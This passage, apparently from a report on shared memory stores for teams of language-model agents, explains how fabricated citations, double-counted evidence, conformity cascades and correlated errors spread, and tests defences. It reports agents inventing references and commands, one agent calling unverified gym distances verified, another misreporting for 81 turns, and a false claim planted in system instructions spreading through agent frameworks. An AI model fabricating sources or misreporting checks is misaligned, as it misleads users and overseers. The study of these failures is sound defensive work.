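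Three examples from AI-Q show how an orchestrator passed on errors while accurately reporting what it had received. In the first, the searcher summarised articles about a new US Space Force office for the region between the Earth and the Moon. It added that the office would share tracking data with NASA, allies and civilian users, which was not in any of the articles. The researcher repeated this and cited two real articles. The orchestrator then reported plans to put the data in shared databases and cited three articles, none of which supported the claim.

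In the second, the researcher invented a procedure for resizing a computer cluster on a schedule, including the commands to type. It cited Google's official documentation, which doesn't contain those commands. The orchestrator kept that citation, also cited another page of documentation, and restated the procedure more vaguely, which made the invention harder to notice.

In the third example, the researcher wrote that large public pension investors held 6–7% of their assets in infrastructure and that pension reserve funds held about 9%. These figures did appear in its material, but it cited an OECD report that did not support them instead of the documents that contained them. The orchestrator copied the figures and the citation. A reader who opened the OECD report might wrongly conclude that the figures were invented.

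To test the tracing method, people classified 50 sentences from AI-Q. The method matched their classifications 76% of the time and their choice of supporting passages 75% of the time. Each step back through the agents adds a chance of error, so the shares in the table are approximate.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator passages from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling it not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6%. The standard errors were three to four points, so these gains could be partly or entirely due to chance. The first change would be easy to make in a store, which could return the original passage alongside each entry.

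### Authority built from citations

Scientists created similar chains long before language models. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) studied a claim about the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. He collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, that addressed the claim. These papers cited one another 675 times in connection with it.

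Greenberg compared ten papers that contained experimental data. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. Three of these, from independent laboratories, examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Later papers mostly ignored the six. The table lists the main distortions he identified.

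| Distortion | What happens | Extent in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Papers ignore data that conflict with the claim | The four supportive papers received 94% of 214 citations, the six critical ones 6% |
| Amplification | Papers cite reviews and other works that contain no data on the claim | 95% of citation paths ran through four reviews by one research group |
| Citation diversion | A paper cites a source but changes its meaning | Three such citations grew into 7,848 paths |
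| Citation transmutation | A hypothesis becomes a fact through citation alone | 27 papers stated one related claim, variously as hypothesis, likelihood or fact |
| Dead-end citation | The cited paper contains nothing on the point | 9 of the 37 citations for that related claim |
| Back-door invention | Authors cite conference abstracts as if they were full papers | 17 citations in seven papers |

A citation path is a chain of citations leading from one paper to another. Suppose three reviews cite one experiment, and three later papers each cite all three reviews. Three more papers then each cite all three of those later papers. This makes 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 paths back to a single experiment. Paths can therefore multiply much faster than citations. In Greenberg's network, supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view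 had 28 paths.

Greenberg then simulated a network in which papers that made the claim also acknowledged comparable critical findings. He measured each paper's authority from the pattern of links, as many search engines do with web pages. Five of the six critical papers now ranked as authorities. A store that ranks entries by how many other entries cite them could make contrary evidence hard to find in the same way.

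Greenberg did no experiments on the claim itself, so his study shows that the belief had a weak foundation, not that it was false. He also did most of the reading and classification, though a second investigator checked 17% of the papers. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in research on a type of lung surgery, where studies cited one another heavily but only twice cited a paper that questioned the surgery. The bias was milder in research on the chemical bisphenol A, where *Selective citation in scientific literature* reports that papers finding harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those finding none. Greenberg's case may therefore be unusually severe.

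### References to works that do not exist

Greenberg studied the misuse of real papers, but language models also invent references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large databases. Some real references fail to match, so the researchers counted only the increase in unmatched references since language models came into wide use. They estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references, assuming the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year.

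Existing checks caught few invented references. About 79% passed moderation on arXiv, and 85% of those in a sample of preprints from bioRxiv, a biology server, remained in the published versions.

Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of references that match no real publication but that Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, already lists as cited by other papers. Their main estimate probably misses some of these, because they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title. An invented reference could therefore pass once enough papers had repeated it.

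*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports 739 invalid citations in 604 of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security, and errors that spread from paper to paper. In its survey, 41.5% of authors admitted copying reference entries without checking them, which can easily spread an invented reference.

In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), the education researcher Ben Williamson describes one such case. A manuscript he handled as a journal editor cited "Education governance and datafication", a paper he had never written. When he searched for it, he found the same title with different authors and a different journal. Tay reports that the supposed paper had 43 citations in Google Scholar, which creates records for some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. The free version of ChatGPT told him the paper existed and cited a web page as its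 source, but that page only cited the paper.

Tay also found citations to the paper in articles dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared. People may therefore have invented the reference, although he doubts the dates are reliable. People have spread made-up references before. *The mystery of the phantom reference* describes how nearly 400 articles cited a paper that the publisher Elsevier had made up only to illustrate its reference format.

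The same invented reference can also appear in two papers without either copying the other. Models combine real authors, journals and keywords in predictable ways, according to an analysis that Digital Humanities Now summarises in *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* Two agents running on the same model may therefore invent the same source separately, in which case their agreement is not evidence that it exists.

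According to Tay, the databases OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar do not appear to create records for references they cannot match. A store should likewise reject a citation to a missing entry. Some wiki software instead creates a blank page for every broken link, which could make a missing source look real.

### The arithmetic of double counting

Suppose a claim starts with odds of 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%. An entry favours the claim by 4 to 1 if it is four times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, multiplies the odds by this ratio for each independent piece of evidence. Five independent entries therefore give

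(1/9) × 4⁵ = 1,024/9

These odds correspond to a probability of 1,024/1,033, or about 99%.

Now suppose that only one of the five agents made an observation and the other four repeated it without checking. Those four would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong, so their entries have a ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged. Because the five entries have only one independent origin, the final odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

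| Independent origins among five entries | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 97% |
| 5 | 99% |

In practice, a reader may not know which agents checked and which merely repeated. Let s be the probability that an agent repeats an earlier entry. Otherwise it makes its own check, which gives the right answer 80% of the time. An entry that agrees with the earlier one then favours the claim by

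(s + 0.8(1 − s)) / (s + 0.2(1 − s))

If s is 0, the ratio is 4. If s is 0.5, meaning that half the agents only repeat earlier entries, the ratio drops to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. One checked entry with a ratio of 4 and four later entries with ratios of 1.5 give odds of (4 × 1.5⁴)/9, or a probability of 69%.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement in this model. An agent that only repeats never contradicts what it read, so one that disagrees must have made its own check. Its entry counts against the claim by 4 to 1, however common repetition is. When s is 0.5, three later entries that agree favour the claim by only 3.4 to 1, so a single entry that disagrees outweighs them. These odds assume that the dissenting agent made a check, but real agents can also disagree because they misread something.

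Agents' results can also lack independence when the agents haven't read one another's entries, because they may all use the same faulty script, rely on the same document or recall the same error from training. This is one reason to record the model and the method in each entry. Repeating a check still has some value. An agent that rereads a test log can catch a copying mistake, but it can't discover from the log alone that the test measured the wrong thing.

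### Tracing entries to their origins

An agent or a person can use the following procedure before relying on a claim that appears in several entries.

1. Write down the exact claim and its conditions, then find the entries that support it and those that contradict it. Search for contrary evidence separately, because the supporting entries may not cite it.
2. Follow each entry's citations until they reach evidence outside the store, such as a log, a measurement or an original document, or until they run out.
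3. Compare the wording at each step with the passage it cites. A "may" could have become an "is", a condition could have disappeared, or a refusal could have become an approval.
4. Group entries that rest on the same evidence. Also group those that share a script or dataset, and those in which the same model answered from memory.
5. Give each group one ratio, based on its best evidence. If an entry has no evidence, give it a ratio of 1.
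6. Multiply the starting odds by these ratios, including ratios below 1 for evidence against the claim. Store the number of independent origins with the result.

Software can do much of the second and fourth steps if entries record their dependencies. Agents may omit a dependency, so the store should also log which entries each agent had in its context when it wrote. An agent may not have relied on every entry it read. If it ran a new test, the result still adds evidence, but those entries may have influenced how the agent interpreted the result, since agents tend to conform to a majority.

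Suppose seven entries say that an invented payment service answers refused requests on its live server with status 200.

| Entry | What it cites | What tracing finds |
|---|---|---|
| A | A log of its own test on the live server | First origin |
| B | Entry A | Repeats A |
| C | Entries A and B | Repeats A |
| D | A log of a separate test with a different script and account | Second origin |
| E | Entries C and D | Repeats A and D |
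| F | The service's manual | The manual describes only the test server |
| G | Nothing | No evidence |

With starting odds of 1 to 9 and a ratio of 4 for each entry, counting all seven as independent would give a probability of over 99.9%. But the entries have only two origins, so the probability is 64%. If both scripts made the same error in reading the server's replies, the two tests would count as one at most, and the probability would be no higher than 31%.

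If the scripts are sound, one more independent test would raise the probability from 64% to 88% if it agreed, or lower the probability to 31% if it disagreed. Ten more entries citing A would not change the probability.

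## Keeping agents from all following the first answer

An agent that traces seven entries back to two origins avoids counting the same evidence twice, but it still lacks the evidence that the other five agents never collected. Agents that read a store before answering may stop collecting evidence altogether. Economists explained in 1992 why this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly.

In Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), 100 diners choose between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours restaurant A, but 99 diners have a private tip that B is better. The one diner with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner works out what the first one's tip must have been. It cancels her own tip, so she falls back on general opinion and also picks A. She would have picked A with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice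 and is in the same position she was. The same is true of every later diner, so all 100 end up in A.

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described the same process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), defines a cascade as a situation in which an agent's best choice no longer depends on its private evidence. The agent's answer then adds nothing to what later agents know.

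### The standard case

Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question one after another, and the right answer is yes. Each agent has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each agent also sees the earlier answers, but not the evidence behind them, and tosses a coin if yes and no seem equally likely.

The first agent follows its evidence. The second gives the same answer if its own evidence agrees and tosses a coin if it doesn't. The probability that both say yes is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595 if yes is right and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195 if no is right. Two yes answers therefore favour yes by 3.05 to 1. Even if the third agent's own evidence favours no by 7 to 3, the combined odds are still 1.31 to 1 for yes, so it says yes whatever its evidence, and so does every agent after it.

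If the first two agents disagree, their answers cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. Each pair starts a correct cascade with probability 0.595, a wrong one with probability 0.195, and neither with probability 0.21. The wrong answer therefore prevails in 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%, of sequences. A cascade begins after two or three agents on average, so a group of 101 leaves nearly all its evidence unused. If all 101 answered independently, the majority would be wrong about 13 times in a million.

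The exact share of wrong cascades depends on how agents break ties. *Impact of Fake Agents on Information Cascades* (2020) models agents that follow their own evidence in a tie instead of tossing a coin. Two matching answers then always reflect two matching pieces of evidence, and that share falls to 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or 16%. But a cascade still lasts forever once it begins.

The result changes if agents record their evidence with their answers, because a later agent can then count all the evidence, including any that went against the recorded answer. The majority of the evidence points to the wrong answer 22% of the time after 3 agents, 8% after 11 and 3% after 21.

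Recorded evidence can also end a cascade, and one published test is enough however many agents have joined. Suppose 98 agents have joined a cascade for yes, and another then publishes evidence for no. The odds for yes drop from 3.05 to 1.31. If the next agent also has evidence for no, its odds for yes are 0.56 and it answers no, so agents' answers depend on their own evidence again.

Language models may be harder to correct. The copy rates that Chen and colleagues measured show that models usually side with a large majority of entries, even when most of those entries are copies. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that agents built on language models fall into a cascade in finite time, but the proof assumes they are ideal Bayesian reasoners.

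A team can use the procedure in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) to test whether its model ignores its own evidence when it sees others' decisions. In one task, the model receives a symptom that points to the correct one of two diagnoses two times out of three, then sees the decisions of one to three advisers. If its diagnosis stays the same when the team swaps the symptom for one that points to the other diagnosis, the model is ignoring the symptom.

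### One false claim in a team of agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied how one false claim becomes the consensus of a small team. Their model treats the team as a network in which each agent reads the messages of certain others. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i relies on the false claim. In each round, an agent that relies on the claim passes it to each of its readers with probability β, and drops it with probability δ. The next value of sᵢ is

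(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)]

where the product covers every agent j that i reads. For five agents that all read one another, the fitted β was 0.37. An agent would then adopt the claim with a probability of 37% after hearing it from one agent, 60% from two and 84% from four. The formula treats each repetition as a fresh chance to persuade, even if all four agents got the claim from the same place.

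While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly messages feed back through it. If every agent reads k others, ρ equals k. Each of the five agents read the other four, so βρ was 0.37 × 4, or 1.48, far above the fitted δ of 0.025.

This condition is a poor warning for one-way chains because it never holds when ρ is zero, even though a claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. The close fit is also weaker support than it looks, because Xie and colleagues adjusted two values to match four points per curve. Their agents were also passing on a meaningless codeword, so the test showed how text travels, not how agents judge a claim. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly uses measurements of a single agent to predict how far a post spreads, but these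 must include how many of the agent's contacts have shared the post.

In the main experiment, Xie and colleagues gave the first agent a false claim in its system-level instructions, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They tested six common frameworks, each with three or four agents. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents worked in a chain. In LangGraph and CrewAI, a manager coordinated the others, and in AutoGen and CAMEL, all agents read a common conversation. All the agents adopted the claim in five of the frameworks, and 89% did in LangChain. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

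These numbers overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because developers build agents to obey system-level instructions. When the researchers instead sent a bare false claim as a normal message, it seldom reached the final result, although it did in 47% of MetaGPT's runs on mathematics problems. Presenting the claim as company policy made it spread much more widely. This is a reason to keep words such as "approved" and "verified" out of the text that agents write to a store, and to record real approvals in a separate field.

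How far a claim spread also depended on where it started. A claim that began with the manager reached every agent in both manager-led frameworks, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 10% of agents in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI. A summary that every agent must read has a similar position in a shared store, so it deserves more checking than a note on a side topic.

Xie and colleagues also conclude that late corrections are harder. They counted the rounds affected before someone intervened, and this number rose from 1.0 to 3.9 as they moved the intervention from step 2 to step 6. But more rounds have passed by step 6, so the count measures accumulated damage, not how strongly the agents resist correction.

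One remedy is a program that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. Claims that follow from the record go through, and claims that contradict it go back to the agent that made them, with the conflicting evidence. The fastest setting labels uncertain claims and lets them pass, the balanced one checks those from influential agents, and the strict one checks them all.

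| Protection | Runs whose final result was free of the false claim | Usable results free of the claim | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Blocking was essential, since with detection on but blocking off, only 3% of runs stayed clean, about the same as with no protection. The program checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, but a store of new findings has no such reference. The fast setting may be the most realistic there, because it needs only a label that separates unconfirmed claims from confirmed ones.

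### Peers who are wrong

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested how a group affects one agent's decision. The agent read five peers' answers and reasons before giving its own answer. The researchers had told some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the deciding agent was right.

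| Misleading peers out of five | GPT-4o, science and mathematics | GPT-4o, ambiguous questions about race | o4-mini, ambiguous questions about race | o4-mini, questions about race with clear facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 51% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 48% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 41% | 88% | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | 29% | 47% | 55% | 83% |
| 5 | 20% | 24% | 28% | 72% |

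One or two misleading peers made little difference, but three caused a marked drop. The reasoning model o4-mini also followed misleading peers, though much less when the text clearly stated the answer. Honest peers helped on the science and mathematics questions, of which GPT-4o alone got only 47% right, so an operator who isolates agents loses this benefit.

Argument length also mattered. When a single misleading peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the model Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on the bias questions with clear facts fell by about 10 percentage points. Long entries in a shared store could likewise have undue influence.

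All the models in this experiment are now old, and the instructions probably increased the effect. The agent was told to base its answer on the other agents' responses and, in the main tests, not to explain its reasoning, so the experiment measured obedience to the instructions as well as conformity.

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) studied a related effect in 13 models, which it calls the Mandela effect after the widespread false memory that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. Each model answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone, then again after a conversation in which other agents supported a wrong answer. In one version of the conversation, these agents had no special roles. In another, one agent stated the falsehood, another invented details, a third agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubts before giving in.

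| Model | Errors alone | After a group without roles | After a group with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 56% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20% | 29% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25% | 69% | 75% |

In another part of the experiment, closer to a shared store, the model saw only a summary of the group's conversation and answered in a new one. When the group had no roles, GPT-4o still got 48% of the questions wrong, but GPT-5's error rate fell to 14%, below the 17.6% it had when answering alone. The results for groups with roles are inconsistent. GPT-5 reportedly lost only 1.67% of its right answers but got 39% of the questions wrong, although a loss that small could have raised its error rate to 19.0% at most.

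In both studies, the researchers instructed the peers to mislead. The results show how models respond to an existing false consensus, but not how often honest agents create one.

### Bias is not the same as error

Combining agents' answers partly cancels out their independent errors, but not a bias they all share, which is a consistent tendency to miss in one direction. Suppose a repair takes 10 hours, but agents' estimates average 8 hours with a standard deviation of 3. The mean of 100 independent estimates will be close to 8 hours, with a standard error of only 0.3. Asking more agents would shrink the standard error without correcting the 2-hour bias. Only comparing the estimates with actual repair times would reveal it.

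Ko and colleagues took their questions about race from a benchmark for social bias, but the accuracy figures do not measure how biased the answers became. In the ambiguous questions, the right answer is that the text does not give enough information. The misleading peers argued for whichever option came after the right one in the list, which could be the stereotyped person or the other one. An agent that followed them gave a wrong answer, but not always a prejudiced one. A team concerned about bias should count how many of the wrong answers match the stereotype.

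### Agents that make the same mistakes

Agents can agree on a wrong answer without reading one another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

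Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so shared training does not explain all of this agreement. Whatever the cause, the agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. Using models from different companies does not guarantee independent answers. Sharing a company raised the agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and by 2.2 on the smaller one, but more accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies. One pair from different companies gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

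Recent tests also find that models share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently made some of the same mistakes, though it compared them on only 46 questions.

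A standard formula turns correlation into a number of independent votes. Suppose K votes each have variance v, and every pair has correlation c. The variance of their average includes K variances of v and K(K − 1) covariances of cv, all divided by K²:

[Kv + K(K − 1)cv]/K² = v[1 + (K − 1)c]/K

If the votes were independent, the variance of their average would be v/K, where v is the variance of a single vote. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that K votes with correlation c are equivalent to only K/[1 + (K − 1)c] independent ones. As K grows, this number approaches 1/c but never exceeds it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for panels of models that judge other models' answers.

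Measured correlations make this limit very low. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding any number of similar judges would raise this to at most 2.6. The best single judge beat the whole panel on two of three datasets, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations.

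*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates how often a majority vote would be wrong with an unlimited number of models. If each model is right with probability α and their underlying tendencies to err have correlation r, the vote is wrong with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√r), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5, the vote is wrong 23% of the time. A majority vote of agents that never read one another's answers could therefore be wrong almost as often as agents in the standard cascade. Because r measures the correlation between underlying tendencies, it is not directly comparable with the 0.391 found among the nine judges' errors.

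### When every agent follows the best result

A store can also narrow what agents try, even if every entry is correct. Suppose method A scores 80 and could reach 85 with more work, while method B scores 70 but would reach 95 after 20 more attempts. If every agent starts from the highest-scoring method in the store, nobody makes those 20 attempts, and the group misses the better method.

But separating agents does not guarantee variety, as the duplicated first steps in *AutoScientists* showed. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness did not remove this similarity within a single model. Agents may therefore start with a narrow range of ideas before any of them reads the shared store.

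Few trials directly measure how sharing affects variety, because most compare scores instead of counting distinct approaches. *The Agentic Scientist* found that workers that shared ended with more similar scores, but quite different programs can have similar scores. Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose songs in several separate groups, offers a better design. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) adapts it to language models. In some groups, agents see how often earlier agents recommended each item, while agents in other groups choose independently. Repeating the experiment with the same items lets researchers separate real preferences from the effects of early choices.

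### Zollman's case for less communication

The philosopher Kevin Zollman examined this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In his computer model, scientists choose between a familiar method and a new one whose success rate they do not know. Each scientist uses the method that currently seems better and sees the results of the colleagues they are connected to. When everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can make the whole community abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In his simulations, communities with fewer connections settled on the better method more often but took longer.

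As a simplified example, suppose a familiar method works half the time and a new one works 60% of the time. Five laboratories each try the new method ten times, and drop it if it succeeds in fewer than half the trials they know about. A laboratory that sees only its own results drops the method 17% of the time. If all five pool their 50 trials, they drop it only 6% of the time, so each laboratory is more likely to keep the better method. But in that 6% of cases, all five drop it together. Without pooling, that would happen only about one time in 8,000, so at least one laboratory would almost always continue and could later convince the others.

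Progress is slower without pooling, because in about 60% of cases at least one laboratory wrongly gives up on the better method and stays with the inferior one until it hears from another. A completely isolated laboratory would never hear, so Zollman's argument supports limited or delayed communication rather than none. He also found that scientists with strong initial opinions could preserve variety, but that combining strong opinions with sparse communication could keep a community divided for too long.

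Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the benefit appears only in a limited range of settings. It is strongest for hard problems, with few scientists, small experiments and methods of nearly equal quality. In the example above, too, if each laboratory ran 100 trials instead of 10, the pooled results would lead them to drop the better method only a few times in a million, so keeping the laboratories separate would mainly cause delay.

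This suggests that agents should share freely when tests are cheap and plentiful. If each test is a costly training run with noisy results, an operator has more reason to keep several lines of work separate. Neither Zollman nor his critics studied language models. Unlike the simulated scientists, language models can make the same mistakes without communicating.

### Choices for the operator of a store

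The simplest precaution is to have agents answer before they read one another's answers. In the standard cascade, if the first 11 agents do this, the share of sequences that settle on the wrong answer drops from 25% to about 7%. With 21 agents, it drops to about 2%. These figures assume that the agents' evidence is independent, so agents built on the same model would gain less.

Xu and colleagues ran the closest test on real agents, using a prompt they call cognitive anchoring. It instructs the agent to establish what it knows first, compare the group's claims with that, and justify any change of mind. With the prompt, GPT-4o lost 17.8% of its right answers after a conversation with a group without roles, down from 46.0%. But the agent already had the group's claims in its context. An operator can ensure that the agent answers first by withholding the store until it has saved an answer, and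 can then store both that answer and the one it gives after reading the store.

Agents should still be able to change their answers. When Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model only on examples of resisting false claims, it lost 38.5% of its right answers even when the group was correct. Adding examples of accepting good advice cut that loss to 1.1%, and the model still resisted most false claims.

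Delaying publication gives several agents time to finish before any of them reads the others' results. AgentRxiv had an accidental delay of this kind, since laboratories could not see one another's unfinished papers, but Schmidgall and Moor did not test different delays. Waiting also causes agents to repeat more of each other's work.

An operator could instead keep a few agents from reading the store throughout the project. Researchers have used isolated agents as a comparison group, but these experiments do not show how many of them a working team should include. Entries from isolated agents need a label recording that the author had not read the store, because later readers otherwise can't tell an independent result from a copy.

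Mixing models is the most tested approach, and the results are modest, as the panels of judges show. An operator should choose models that make different errors on the kind of question the team handles, and not assume that models from different companies will do so. Adding a model that runs a test or opens an original document helps more than adding one that answers from memory.

Finally, a team can reserve part of its budget for repeating important results, including failures. In the laboratory example, one set of ten trials wrongly rejects the better method 17% of the time. Requiring two separate sets to fail before rejecting the method reduces this to 3%. It also makes a bad method more likely to survive. One that works only 40% of the time would survive the first rule in 37% of cases and the second in 60%. Repetition is most worthwhile when the idea could bring a large gain or when many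 later entries depend on the result. The agent experiments described here did not test this kind of reserve, though the program that Xie and colleagues built similarly gave extra checks to claims from influential agents.

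## Resolving contradictions and withdrawing wrong entries

A shared store eventually contains entries that disagree. For example, one agent may record that a service answers within 5 seconds while another records 15, or a repeated test may fail to reproduce a result that dozens of later entries rely on. An agent or a person then has to notice the conflict, decide which entry to withdraw, and find everything that agents derived from it. Agents often fail to notice an error even when the evidence against it is already in their context.

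### Evidence that agents had and did not use

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 68 of the runs (72%), a message or observation contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of the 68. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

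The share was highest for Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. Of its 29 failed runs, 90% contained contradicting evidence, compared with 64% of the 59 runs by a system called CaptainAgent. Magentic-One's runs were much longer, so there was probably more time for contrary evidence to appear.

An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the error, and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but was still based on the false belief, so the agents soon returned to the same loop.

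Such a belief can last for many turns. In a run from another collection, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Alex to reply. Two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their figures do not show how often agents notice a contradiction and then succeed. A language model, Claude, annotated every run. In 59% of the 88 runs that allowed a comparison, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake that people marked as decisive. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison for Claude's judgements about unused evidence.

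Contradictions are harder to notice in a large store, because conflicting entries may never appear in the same context. An agent that reads 8 of 160 entries at random sees a particular pair only about once in 450 readings (8/160 × 7/159). Ranked retrieval brings entries on the same topic together more often, but it is safer to have software compare each new entry with the most similar existing ones when an agent submits it.

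### Contradictions that are only apparent

Two entries contradict each other only if they concern the same thing and the same time, under the same definition and conditions. Chen and colleagues' stores contained true contradictions. If one entry gives a company's revenue for a quarter as 28.35 million and another gives 28.36 million for the same quarter, at least one is wrong.

Other entries contradict each other only because the facts changed between them. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) describes a test with 530 questions about 1,936 stored statements. In one example, Jamie says "I work remote" and later reports having just switched to the office. Both statements were true when Jamie made them. The test also covers facts with an expiry date, questions about the past, and values that changed and then changed back. If Jamie returned to remote work, for instance, the first statement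 would be correct again.

When two counts use different definitions, one can look like a measurement error. In Saboia Moreira and Sweet's audit, a program had answered all 20 questions if every reply counted as an answer, but only 14 if an answer needed evidence. Both counts could stay in the store if each were labeled with its definition, though only the second measured what the researchers wanted to know.

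Other contradictions arise because the entries apply under different conditions. The internal service in Wilson's example had a documented limit of 5 seconds but needed 15 during batch processing. Deleting either figure would lose useful information, but adding "during batch processing" to the second removes the conflict.

### Facts that become invalid without notice

A new entry can also invalidate an old one without mentioning it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this in the memory of personal assistants. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later that they have broken a leg. The second statement doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that has read both should not recommend the usual bike ride.

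Each of the 400 cases has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes that it does, for instance by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The third asks for something that depends on the new situation, such as a plan for this week's commute. The relevant conversations are mixed with unrelated ones in a history of up to 150,000 tokens.

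The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted false assumptions in the questions, and they did not always use the new information when they found it. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from this test in which a memory system retrieved the newer evidence and still gave unsuitable advice in 78.6% of cases.

Some of the cases are open to dispute. In one, a user who said they were used to life in Portland later finds a desert scorpion in their boot. The expected answer is that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday. An agent should mark the old entry as doubtful and look for confirmation, though a test that accepts only one answer might not give it credit for doing so.

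Xiong and colleagues adapted the test to teams. One agent leaves, four others change the shared plans, and the first agent returns with its old memory. In their example, the team has replaced the hotel and the railway has changed the departure time, so part of the itinerary the agent remembers is out of date. Restoring all of its memory brings back the old hotel booking, but wiping it loses the details that are still valid.

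The software first removes entries that somebody has explicitly replaced or revoked. A model then looks for changes that might affect the remaining entries, and a second check examines each suspected pair of change and entry. Entries must also pass tests of permission, date, relevance and provenance before the agent sees them.

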